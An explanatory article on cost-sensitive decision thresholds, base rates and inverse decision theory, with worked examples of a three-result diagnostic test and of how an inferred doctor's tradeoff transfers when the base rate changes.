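# Inferring human tradeoffs from decisions and applying them where base rates differ

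## How base rates and the costs of errors set a decision threshold

People's decisions under uncertainty reveal something about their values. An emergency doctor who treats for a heart attack when the chance of one is only one in ten must think a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary treatment, while a colleague who waits for even odds weighs the two errors equally. Researchers in preference learning, the part of machine learning which tries to learn what people want, would like to infer such tradeoffs from observed decisions so that systems that decide or advise on people's behalf can respect them. But the amount of evidence a person requires before acting also depends on how common the condition is among the people they see. Symptoms that justify treatment in a cardiac ward may not justify it in a general practice, even if the doctor's values are the same in both places.

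The theory of how values and base rates combine is several decades old and developed in separate fields. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the central formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 within signal detection theory, the study of how an observer tells a signal from noise. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) presented a version for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. In machine learning, the standard account is Elkan's (2001) *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

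### Two errors and one number

A decision maker must choose whether to act on a case that either has some condition or lacks it. Acting might mean treating a patient, searching a suitcase or convicting a defendant. The two possible errors are a false alarm, which is acting on a case without the condition, and a miss, which is failing to act on a case with it. The base rate, written π, is the share of cases in the population that have the condition. The posterior, written p, is the probability that a particular case has the condition, given the evidence the decision maker has seen.

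Errors happen because the evidence is usually ambiguous. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for glaucoma, in which the pressure inside the eye runs from 0 to 40 in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. A reading of 30 can come from either, so no rule will sort all such eyes correctly, but changing the rule can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

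How much of one to accept for less of the other depends on their costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each counted as what the error adds to the cost of having decided correctly on the same case. If the decision maker acts, there is a probability of 1 − p that the case lacks the condition, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If they hold back, the expected cost is pM. Acting is at least as good as holding back when

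(1 − p)F ≤ pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F ≤ p(F + M), and dividing by F + M gives

p ≥ F/(F + M) = c.

The cost parameter c is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The best rule is therefore to act whenever the posterior is at least c. A person's probability threshold is the lowest posterior at which they actually act. For an optimal decision maker, this threshold equals c, which is why *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) can propose inferring c from behaviour.

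A miss is (1 − c)/c times as bad as a false alarm, so c = 0.5 means the errors are equally bad, and a low c means misses are worse. In an illustration from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist calls women back for further examination when the probability of breast cancer reaches 5%. That is the right threshold for someone who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless recall. A 2% threshold implies a ratio of 49. In their figures, lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% raises the number of cancers caught from 80 to 95 per 100, and the number of false alarms from 20 to 50 per 100 women without cancer. Which threshold is better depends on c, which these figures don't determine.

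Correct decisions usually have costs too. Suppose a treatment averts an illness entirely but has side effects that cost 1 unit for anyone who takes it, and the untreated illness costs 10 units. Treating then costs 1 whether or not the patient is ill, leaving an ill patient untreated costs 10, and leaving a healthy one untreated costs nothing. Treating a healthy person is 1 unit worse than not treating them, and not treating an ill person is 9 units worse than treating them, so c = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any table of four such costs ranks decision rules in the same order as a table in which correct decisions cost nothing, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The only condition that matters in practice is that a correct decision is better than an error on each kind of case. Elkan notes that when this condition fails, one action is best whatever the evidence.

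The value of c depends only on differences between outcomes for the same kind of case, so it is fairly robust to bookkeeping errors. Elkan criticises a public data set of German loan applications that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing one who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both refusals should have the same cost; the 1 is really a forgone profit. Totals computed from the published costs are therefore wrong, but the threshold is still correct. Under both the published and the corrected costs, refusing is 1 unit worse than lending for a good customer and 5 units better for a bad one, so the bank should refuse once the chance of default reaches one in six. The drawback is that c does not reflect the size of the stakes. Errors that cost $1 and $9 yield the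 same c as errors that cost $1,000 and $9,000.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula is the same one applied to medicine. They put the treatment threshold at 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(H + B), where B is the net benefit of treating an ill patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The formula assumes that the values of the outcomes do not depend on the probability of disease, an assumption that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) examine in *The threshold model revisited*. They describe patients who have had one blood clot and might take anticoagulants to prevent another. If the doctor defines the disease as the next clot, the calculation counts the harm of that clot twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the harm of leaving it untreated. They propose defining the disease as the predisposition to clots, setting its probability to 1, and asking how high the risk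 of another clot must be before treatment does more good than harm. The original formula still holds for conditions that doctors can define separately from the outcomes of treatment.

### From probability to evidence

Decision makers see evidence, a test result or a shadow on an X-ray, and have to get from there to a posterior. The likelihood ratio, L, measures how strongly a piece of evidence points to the condition: it is how many times more probable that evidence is in cases with the condition than in cases without it. Bayes' rule takes its simplest form in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

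p/(1 − p) = L × π/(1 − π).

Odds rise with probability, so p ≥ c amounts to p/(1 − p) ≥ c/(1 − c). Substituting the right-hand side of Bayes' rule and dividing by the prior odds, π/(1 − π), turns the optimal rule into

L ≥ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − π)/π].

The quantity on the right is the evidence cutoff, the strength of evidence at which the decision maker should start to act. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the rule in the same two steps, first comparing posterior odds with payoffs alone, then bringing in the prior odds. If the evidence is a continuous score, such as an antibody level, and higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios, a cutoff on L is equivalent to a cutoff on the score.

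The two versions of the rule lead to the same decisions, but the probability threshold c depends only on values, while the evidence cutoff is the product of a term for values and a term for the base rate. Many combinations of the two terms therefore give the same cutoff. For example, a cutoff of 4/9 is right both for someone with c = 0.1 when 20% of cases have the condition and for someone with c of about 0.31 when half of them do.

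Base rates and the costs of errors should both affect what a person decides, but the costs should not affect how confident the person is about what is true. *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments* (Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour. A radiologist who learns that the patient smokes should report a tumour on the basis of a fainter shadow, and should also be more confident that the tumour is there. If a delay in treatment would be very harmful, that is also a reason to report a tumour on the basis of a fainter shadow, but not a reason to be more confident that it is there.

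The base rate and the costs of errors often move the cutoff in opposite directions. Landy mentions airport baggage screeners, for whom a miss could be catastrophic, which favors a low cutoff, but bombs are so rare that the base rate favors a high one. Swets and colleagues report an estimate for an explosives detector that would catch 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. In ordinary operation it would produce 5 million false alarms for every bomb found. By the formula, searching every flagged bag is worthwhile only if missing a bomb is at least 5 million times as bad as an unnecessary search. That may well be true, since an unnecessary search does so little harm, but the detector's accuracy alone is not enough to establish it.

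Swets and colleagues use blood tests for HIV to show how far the cutoff can move. Manufacturers set the cutoffs when laboratories used the tests to screen donated blood, and did not change them when doctors began using the same tests to diagnose people. The costs of errors had changed, because a false alarm now meant a frightened person and more tests rather than a discarded pint of blood. The base rates differed far more. Estimates of the number infected per 100,000 were 30 among low-risk blood donors, 150 among military recruits and 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that, with the costs held constant, the best cutoff on the likelihood ratio falls from about 3,000 at the lowest of these rates to nearly 1 at the highest.

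The Youden index, which *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) describes as the most widely used criterion for choosing cutoffs, ignores both the base rate and the costs of errors. It picks the cutoff that maximises the sum of the share of ill people whom the test flags and the share of healthy people whom it clears. This amounts to acting when L is at least 1, which by the formula above is optimal only when c equals π. In a survey of a population where few people are ill and the errors are about equally costly, the index produces too many false positives. De Paula and colleagues also warn about where π should come from. If a study recruits 100 patients and 100 healthy volunteers, half its sample is ill, but that share reflects the recruitment and doesn't estimate the base rate among the people who will later take the test.

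### A test with three results

For example, suppose a test for an illness returns a low, middle or high result. The probabilities of these results are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in people who are ill, and 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 in healthy people. A doctor must use the result to decide whether to treat, and regards a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, so c = 0.1. The doctor works in a population where the base rate is 20%. This is the source setting, where an observer would learn the doctor's tradeoff. The target setting, where somebody wants to use that tradeoff, has a base rate of 2%.

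Of 1,000 people in the source setting, 200 are ill and 800 are healthy. Of these, 60 ill people and 200 healthy people get a middle result, so the posterior probability of illness after a middle result is 60/260, or 23.1%. Of 1,000 people in the target setting, only 20 are ill and 980 are healthy. Of these, 6 ill people and 245 healthy people get a middle result, so the posterior is 6/251, or 2.4%. The same calculation gives the posteriors for the other results.

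| Result | Probability if ill | Probability if healthy | Likelihood ratio | Posterior, source (π = 20%) | Posterior, target (π = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 23.1% | 2.4% |
| High | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% | 19.7% |

With a probability threshold of 10%, the doctor should treat middle and high results in the source setting but only high results in the target setting. The evidence cutoff gives the same answer. In the source setting it is (1/9) × 4 = 0.44, which the middle result's likelihood ratio of 1.2 exceeds. In the target setting it is (1/9) × 49 = 5.4, which only the high result's likelihood ratio exceeds. The doctor's values are the same in both settings. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 9, treating a patient with a middle result in the source setting has an expected cost of 0.77, compared with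 2.08 for not treating. In the target setting, the expected costs are 0.98 for treating and 0.22 for not treating.

The change from one setting to the other is a label shift, meaning that the base rate changes while the evidence that each class of case produces stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of pneumonia, which becomes more common between August and January but looks no different on a chest X-ray. Under this assumption, Elkan proves a formula for converting old posteriors into new ones without going back to the test. In odds form, the formula multiplies the old posterior odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Here the ratio is (1/49)/(1/4) = 4/49, so the high result's odds of 3 to 1 in the source setting become 12 to 49 in the target setting, which is the 19.7% probability in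 the table.

The conversion matters because a threshold of c leads to good decisions only if the probabilities compared with it are accurate enough. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) ask for calibration, which means that among cases given probability p, a share p have the condition. They note that a single fixed decision requires only that the probabilities fall on the correct side of c, however inaccurate they are elsewhere. Software that had learned its probabilities in the source setting would fail even this weaker requirement in the target setting, because it would still report 23.1%, which is above the 10% threshold, for a middle result whose true posterior is 2.4%.

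Because the test has only three results, some changes in the base rate don't change the doctor's decision rule. With c at 0.1, a middle result justifies treatment wherever the base rate is above about 8.5%, so a fall from 20% to 10% would not change the rule. A high result justifies treatment down to a base rate of about 0.9%, below which the doctor should treat nobody on this test alone. Above about 44%, the doctor should treat everyone, because even patients with a low result are likely enough to be ill.

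## Inferring the cost tradeoff from observed decisions

An optimal decision maker acts when the posterior is at least c, so an observer who knows the posteriors can infer c from the decisions. If a doctor treats a patient who has a 15% chance of being ill, c is at most 0.15. If the same doctor sends home a patient with a 5% chance, c is more than 0.05. Inverse decision theory is the general method for inferring the costs of errors under which observed decisions, or a rule that people already follow, would be optimal.

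Laidlaw and Russell give two reasons to infer the tradeoff from people's decisions rather than ask them how bad they think each error is. Observers often have records of decisions but no access to the people who made them, and people who do answer may find it hard to judge such tradeoffs in the abstract.

### Working backwards from a medical standard

The method comes from medicine. Laidlaw and Russell credit it to a 2005 doctoral thesis by Davies and to *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006), which both came from research on cervical cancer screening. Researchers need the base rate, the accuracy of the tests and the costs of the outcomes to calculate the best treatment strategy. They can estimate the base rate and the accuracy from data, but the costs combine patients' health with money and are hard to specify. When doctors widely accept a strategy, however, researchers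 can assume that it is optimal and find the set of costs that would make it so.

An earlier conference abstract by Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, gives some numbers. Under the standard of care, a woman has a Pap smear, then a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification) if the smear is positive, then a biopsy if the colposcopy is positive. Doctors treat her only if the biopsy is positive. The researchers took the tests' accuracy from the literature and from a sample of 624 women, and worked backwards from the last decision. If the standard of care is optimal, no alternative has a lower expected cost, so each comparison with an alternative gives a linear inequality that the costs must satisfy.

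One of these inequalities concerns the biopsy, which every woman with a positive colposcopy must undergo so that some healthy women are spared an unnecessary treatment. Swartz and colleagues found that treating straight after a positive colposcopy would be better if the net loss from treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the added cost of a biopsy. Doctors who insist on the biopsy therefore act as if the loss is at least that large. The researchers combined the inequalities to derive a lower bound of 0.0862 on the ratio of costs to benefits. If this ratio is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, c is at least 0.079, and a miss is at most about 11.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

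These bounds describe the doctors' values only if the standard of care is optimal, and the same group of researchers reached different conclusions about whether it is. The 2006 paper found evidence in favour of the standard. In *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007) found that it was probably not optimal, and that it would be better to require a biopsy for every woman with a positive Pap smear. They point out that the method is still useful in that case, because one can ask whether the costs that would justify the standard are reasonable. But the method then serves to criticise the rule and no longer reveals what the people who follow it care about.

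### The formal problem

Laidlaw and Russell were the first to analyze the method statistically. They asked when c is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it uniquely, and how many decisions an observer needs to estimate it.

In their set-up, each case consists of some evidence, X, and a true state, Y, which is 1 if the case has the condition and 0 if not. The distribution D specifies how often each combination of X and Y occurs, so it includes the base rate. The decision maker sees X but not Y, and follows the rule with the lowest expected cost. The observer knows D and has a record of the evidence and decision in each of m independent cases. The record doesn't need to include Y.

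The four possible costs affect which rule is best only through c. To prove this, let C₀₀ and C₁₁ be the costs of correctly holding back and correctly acting, and let F and M again be what a false alarm and a miss add to them. Let a rule's simplified cost be its expected cost if a false alarm cost c, a miss cost 1 − c and correct decisions cost nothing. The rule's actual expected cost is F + M times its simplified cost, plus (1 − π)C₀₀ + πC₁₁. The added term depends on the base rate but is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect which rule is best.

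To estimate c, the observer uses D to calculate the posterior for each case in the record. The estimate ĉ can be any value that is above the highest posterior at which the decision maker held back and no higher than the lowest posterior at which they acted.

### How many decisions are enough

How close ĉ is to c depends on whether the record includes cases near the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that ĉ is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

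m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

Here m is the number of observed decisions, ε is the largest error in c that the observer will accept, δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error, and the logarithm is natural. p_c measures how densely cases cluster around the threshold. A random case has a probability of at least p_c ε of having a posterior within ε above c, and at least the same probability of having one within ε below c.

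For example, suppose posteriors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that p_c = 1, and the observer wants to know c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. Since log(40) is about 3.69, they need 3.69/0.02, which rounds up to 185 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, they need 1,845.

In the proof, the observer needs at least one case in the strip just above c and one in the strip just below. The probability that m cases all miss the upper strip is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is less than e^(−m p_c ε), and the bound on m makes this at most δ/2. The same is true of the lower strip, so the probability of missing either is at most δ. If both strips contain a case, the person acted on a case with a posterior of at most c + ε and did not act on one with a posterior of at least c − ε, so ĉ lies between them. Laidlaw and Russell also show that no other method can do much better.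 For some problems, any method fails too often if it has fewer than log(1/(2δ))/(8p_c ε) decisions, which is about 14 in the example. This lower bound depends on p_c and ε in the same way as the bound on m, but with different constants.

Predicting a person's decisions takes less data than learning their c. A standard result in learning theory is that a number of decisions proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough to predict future decisions with an error rate of ε, however the posteriors are distributed. If hardly any patients have posteriors between 10% and 40%, an observer who puts the doctor's c at 0.35 when it is 0.1 will still predict nearly every decision correctly. The mistake will matter if the observer uses the estimate in a population where many patients fall in that range. Laidlaw and Russell give this as one reason for measuring success by the error in c rather than by the error in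 predictions.

If there is no uncertainty, an observer cannot learn c. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who has tested negative for a dangerous disease on a test that is never wrong. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, so an observer learns nothing from the decision about how a person weighs public health against freedom of movement. People might well disagree about a traveller who has symptoms and no test result. Under the estimation rule, acting when the posterior is 1 shows only that c is at most 1, and holding back when it is 0 shows only that c is at least 0. A person with c = 0.4 and one with c = 0.6 would always make identical decisions, so for at least one of them, any estimation method will be wrong by at least 0.1 at least half the time.

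The cases closest to the threshold are therefore the most informative, and probably also the hardest for the person to decide. Some methods for learning preferences deliberately ask questions that people find easy to answer. Laidlaw and Russell conclude that making decisions easier for the person makes the person's preferences harder to infer.

### People who do not use the best rule

Real decision makers aren't optimal. Laidlaw and Russell model this by assuming that a person considers only some of the possible decision rules and picks the best of those. For instance, a hurried emergency doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate but use them as well as possible.

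If the observer knows which rules the person considers, the problem is hardly any harder. The observer replaces the posterior with one that reflects the restriction. For a doctor who ignores part of the evidence, this is just the probability of illness given the part that the doctor uses. The decisions still switch at c, and the same bound on m applies, with p_c now measuring how densely these new posteriors cluster around the threshold. (Laidlaw and Russell also require that raising c only ever turns decisions to act into decisions not to act, which is true of rules that ignore part of the evidence.)

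An observer who is wrong about the restriction can badly misestimate c. Suppose the test with low, middle and high results is used in a population with a base rate of 20%, by a doctor with c = 10% who notices only whether a result is high. Of 1,000 people, 80 ill and 760 healthy ones have a result that isn't high, so the posterior for such a result is 9.5%. That is just under the doctor's threshold, so the doctor treats only patients with high results. An observer who assumes that the doctor distinguishes all three results sees patients with middle results, who have a 23.1% chance of illness, go untreated, and concludes that c is between 23.1% and 75%. An observer who knows about the restriction correctly concludes that c is between 9.5% and 75%.

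If the observer doesn't know which evidence the person uses, they have to work that out from the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell represent this as a family of possible classes of rules, and show that, leaving out logarithmic factors, the required number of decisions grows in proportion to

(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c.

The VC dimension d measures how varied the rules in the family are. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into "act" and "don't act" in every possible way. The quantity α limits how abruptly the disagreement between classes can change as c changes. When ε is small, the 1/ε² term dominates, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions.

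Two people with different values can make almost identical decisions if they also weigh the evidence differently. In one of Laidlaw and Russell's constructions, with p_c = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, one person has c = 0.5 and the other has c of about 0.57, and they disagree on only 8 cases in 10,000. If they weighed the evidence the same way, they would disagree on about 80. An observer has to wait for one of these rare cases to tell the two people apart.

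Sometimes no such case exists. In another construction, two pieces of evidence are always either both positive or both negative. One person has c = 0.4 and acts when the first piece is positive, while another has c = 0.6 and acts when the second is. Each uses the best rule for the evidence they look at, and they always make the same decision, so an observer cannot tell them apart with any amount of data. The condition on α rules out such coincidences. When it holds and a person uses only a few features of each case, the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to the number of features they use, but only logarithmically with the number available.

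Laidlaw and Russell prove that assuming only that people are nearly optimal, with an expected cost close to the lowest possible, isn't enough to identify c. If few cases have posteriors near the threshold, misplacing the threshold raises expected cost very little, so a nearly optimal person's decisions may fit a value of c that is far from their own. Laidlaw and Russell's models also assume that people try to minimise expected cost, which many behavioural economists doubt.

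### Noise, learning and the choice to gather more evidence

A further difficulty is that people are inconsistent. If a doctor treats one patient with an 8% chance of illness and sends home another with a 12% chance, no value of ĉ fits both decisions. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that decisions are partly random, and that the log odds of acting are

[pM − (1 − p)F] / β,

where F and M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and β is the amount of noise. A person is then equally likely to act or not when p = c, and becomes more predictable as p moves away from it. Multiplying F, M and β by the same number changes nothing, so the decisions reveal only the ratio of the costs. Laidlaw and Russell avoid this kind of model because people's mistakes are often systematic rather than random.

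In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) infer the cost tradeoff from language models' decisions, with deferring the decision as a third option. They gave DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5 descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks, and asked for a probability of illness and, separately, for a decision. They needed the probabilities because different combinations of costs and beliefs can lead to the same decision. The inferred costs accounted for between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs the models gave when asked directly about the task accounted for between 24% and 58%. The comparison somewhat favors the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions, but the gap is large for three of the four models.

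The inferred tradeoff changed when the researchers added a probability of illness to the prompt, which is a more worrying result for anyone who wants to reuse it. The models then deferred less often, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. The probability should have affected only their beliefs, but it also changed their apparent values.

People may also still be learning what to do when an observer watches them, as a doctor might in the first months of a new job. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards. If the observer assumes only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average shortfall from the best action shrinks to zero, the observer can learn which action is best but not by how much. Someone who always chooses the same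 option might value the others nearly as highly or not at all.

The observer can learn more if the learner keeps making mistakes of a known kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner whose reward estimates converge to the true rewards, and who chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times the option's estimated reward. In the long run, the difference in reward between two options equals the logarithm of the ratio of their choice frequencies, divided by the constant. An observer who knows the constant can therefore estimate the difference from these frequencies, with an average error that shrinks to zero. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

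The weaker result may be enough for inverse decision theory. An observer who learns the best action for each test result, and knows the posterior for each, can bound c. In the doctor example, though, the outcome of treatment varies among patients with the same test result, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to random rewards.

When people can gather more evidence before they decide, their behavior can also reveal the size of the stakes, which c leaves out, because people do more tests when errors are more costly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) includes the case of someone who makes observations one at a time until they are ready to choose between two hypotheses. Each observation costs 1 unit, so the costs of errors are measured in observations. The observer watches the same person in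 several environments and knows the average number of observations they make in each. The costs of errors vary between these environments while the prior stays the same, whereas a doctor who moves to a population with a different base rate has the same costs but a new prior. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, infer how much a person cares about accuracy, speed and the cost of tests. Their model allows for a choice between tests and for the risk that a complication will arise before the person decides.

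### Why the observer must know the base rate

All of Laidlaw and Russell's results assume that both the decision maker and the observer know the distribution D. The decision maker needs it to turn evidence into a posterior, and the observer needs it to infer that posterior. Jarrett and van der Schaar likewise take the prior as known, from medical experience or the literature. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the assumption rarely holds in practice, but note that statisticians have many ways to estimate a distribution from samples. An observer can use these methods to estimate D, but the decision maker may have had a different distribution in mind. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, try to infer priors and costs together from people's movements and estimates, and find that the two can be hard to tell apart.

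In the three-result example, suppose first that everyone knows the base rates. At a base rate of 20%, an observer sees the doctor treat patients with middle and high results but not those with low ones. The doctor treats at a posterior of 23.1% but not at 3.4%, so c is between these values, and a miss is between 3.3 and 28 times as bad as a false alarm. The true figure is 9. Watching the doctor for longer won't narrow the interval for c, because no patient has a posterior inside it. For a small enough ε, p_c is zero and the bound on m doesn't apply.

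Observing decisions at a different base rate helps because it changes the posteriors. At 2%, the doctor treats high results, which have a posterior of 19.7%, but not middle results, which have a posterior of 2.4%. Combining the two settings narrows the interval for c only slightly, to between 3.4% and 19.7%. Other base rates would narrow it more. The doctor treats a middle result at a base rate of 10%, where its posterior is 11.8%, but not at 8%, where its posterior is 9.4%, so these two decisions place c between 9.4% and 11.8%.

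| Base rate | Results the doctor treats | c is above | c is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Middle and high | 3.4% | 23.1% |
| 2% | High only | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| 10% | Middle and high | 1.6% | 11.8% |
| 8% | High only | 9.4% | 51.1% |
| All four combined | | 9.4% | 11.8% |

Changes in the base rate can therefore provide information about c that a coarse test does not, but only if the observer and the doctor both know about them. An observer who thinks the base rate is 20% in a clinic where it is 2% will see the doctor treat only patients with high results and conclude that c is between 23.1% and 75%, which excludes the true value.

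Data from two settings can sometimes expose such an error. The doctor who notices only whether a result is high would treat only high results, whether the base rate is 20% or 2%. An observer who assumes that this doctor uses all three results would infer that c is above 23.1% in the first setting and at most 19.7% in the second, which is impossible if the doctor's values are the same in both. The observer can tell that an assumption is wrong, but not which one, because a doctor who uses all three results and believes that the base rate in the first setting is 5% would make the same decisions.

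## When an inferred threshold goes wrong after the base rate changes

An observer who has inferred a doctor's tradeoff usually wants to use it elsewhere, for instance in software that advises doctors at another clinic. The software could reuse the test result at which the doctor starts to treat, the probability at which the doctor starts to treat, the share of patients the doctor treats, or the cost parameter c. All four fit the doctor's decisions equally well in the source setting. When the base rate changes, they can lead to different decisions, and only c, combined with newly calculated posteriors, reliably leads to the right ones.

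### What survives the change

In the three-result example, the doctor has c = 0.1 and treats patients with middle or high results at a base rate of 20%. At 2%, the doctor should treat only patients with high results. We can compare rules by their average loss over all patients, counting 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a miss.

Software that keeps the old evidence cutoff still treats people with middle or high results. Of 1,000 people in the target setting, it treats 294 of the 980 healthy ones and misses 2 of the 20 ill ones, so its loss per case is (294 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9)/1,000 = 0.0312. The right rule here is to treat only high results, which gives 49 false alarms and 8 misses, for a loss of 0.0121. Treating nobody gives 20 misses, for a loss of 0.018. The old rule's loss is therefore about 2.6 times the right rule's, and higher than the loss from treating nobody. The old rule fails because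 the base-rate term in the evidence cutoff, (1 − π)/π, was 4 in the source setting and is 49 in the target setting.

A probability threshold of 10% does no better if the software learned its probabilities in the source setting. The software still reports 23.1% for a middle result, so the loss is also 0.0312. As long as the software assumes a base rate of 20%, each probability it reports corresponds to a single likelihood ratio, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to the evidence cutoff.

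Someone who can't retrain the software can move the threshold instead. Let πₛ and πₜ be the source and target base rates, and let t be the threshold to apply to the old probabilities. Reversing Elkan's conversion of posterior odds gives

t/(1 − t) = [c/(1 − c)] × [πₛ/(1 − πₛ)] / [πₜ/(1 − πₜ)].

In the example, the right-hand side is (1/9) × (49/4) = 1.36, so t is about 58%. A doctor whose own threshold is 10% would have to set the software's threshold to 58%. The software would then correctly treat only patients with high results, for whom it reports a probability of 75%.

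*Attention-Driven CNNs as a Strong Default for HER2 Prediction from DCE-MRI* describes an adjustment of this kind. The researchers trained models to predict from breast scans whether a tumour is HER2-positive, a feature that affects treatment. Half the cases in each training batch were positive, compared with about 24% of the whole group. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the formula would move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.76. On the validation data, the best threshold for every model was between 0.65 and 0.75, and the researchers used 0.7.

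Keeping the share of patients treated fixed is even worse, with a loss of 0.0417. The doctor treats 42% of patients in the source setting. To match that in the target setting, the software has to treat everyone with a high or middle result, who make up 31% of patients, and about one in six of those with a low result. When an illness becomes rarer, the software should require stronger evidence before treating, but fewer patients show such evidence, so it can only keep the share fixed by lowering its standard.

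A variant matches the share to the expected base rate. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening by chest X-ray, set one of its two cutoffs this way, at the value where the predicted proportion of abnormal images was closest to the proportion in the screening programme. This method is sensible for estimating how many people have a condition, but it ignores how harmful each kind of error is. In the three-result example, it would treat 2% of patients, about a third of those with high results, for a loss of 0.0161.

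Software that keeps c and recalculates the posteriors treats only the high results, which is the right rule. Someone still has to find the new base rate, and each kind of error must be as bad in the new setting as in the old one.

| What the software keeps | Whom it treats in the target setting | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence cutoff | Middle and high results | 0.0312 |
| Probability threshold, with source-trained probabilities | Middle and high results | 0.0312 |
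| Share of patients treated (42%) | Middle and high results, and about one in six low results | 0.0417 |
| Cost parameter, with fresh posteriors | High results only | 0.0121 |
| Nothing | Nobody | 0.0180 |

The estimate of c also has to be precise enough for the new setting. The doctor's decisions in the source setting show only that c is between 3.4% and 23.1%. Any estimate up to 19.7% leads to the right rule in the target setting. An estimate of 21% fits the doctor's past decisions just as well, but software that used it would treat nobody there.

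### How far the base rate can move

A result with likelihood ratio L justifies treatment when L × π/(1 − π) is at least c/(1 − c). Solving for the base rate gives

π ≥ c / [c + (1 − c)L].

With c = 0.1, this gives break-even base rates for the three-result test of 0.9% for a high result, 8.5% for a middle one and 43.8% for a low one. The rule learned at a base rate of 20% is to treat middle and high results. It stays right for base rates from 8.5% to 43.8%, so the base rate can halve or double without making the rule wrong.

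Just outside this range, the mistake adds little loss. At a base rate π between 0.9% and 8.5%, the old rule's loss per case is 0.025 − 0.295π higher than the right rule's. The difference is 0.0014 at a base rate of 8%, 0.010 at 5% and 0.019 at 2%. Below about 3.6%, the old rule is worse than treating nobody. Moving a rule from a low base rate to a high one also does harm, because it misses more ill people. If the doctor had worked at 2% and the software then treated only high results at 20%, it would leave 80 of every 200 ill people untreated instead of 20, and its loss would be 0.076 instead of 0.042.

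The range of base rates over which the same decisions are right is wider for stronger tests. If a test has only two results, with likelihood ratios of 100 and 1/100, a person with c = 0.1 should act on the positive result and not on the negative one at any base rate from 0.1% to 92%. The base rate matters most when many cases have ambiguous evidence.

This may help to explain why some experiments find little harm from a shift. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, and a conventional text classifier. For each model, they set a confidence threshold that 80% of cases met, then resampled five public datasets to change how common each class was. Averaged over 200 moderate shifts, Jev's error rate among the cases that met the threshold rose from 20.5% to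 20.9% when classifying financial sentiment and from 3.1% to 3.9% when classifying types of question. The other classifier's error rate changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points on any dataset. Stronger shifts made Jev's calibration worse on all five datasets.

These averages include both shifts that make a task easier and shifts that make it harder, so they are a poor guide to the harm from any one shift. Iqbal and colleagues also count every error equally, whereas in the three-result example a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The base rate in that example also falls by a factor of ten.

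### Misreading the person's values

Assuming the wrong base rate can also lead an observer to infer the wrong c. Suppose an observer assumes the national base rate of 2%, but the doctor works at a clinic where it is 20%. The observer sees the doctor treat middle and high results but not low ones. At a base rate of 2%, the posterior for a middle result would be 6/251, or about 2.4%. The observer therefore concludes that c is at most 2.4%, and that the doctor thinks a miss is at least 245/6, or about 41, times as bad as a false alarm. The true figure is 9. The observer overestimates how much the doctor fears missing an illness because the illness is more common at the clinic than the observer assumed.

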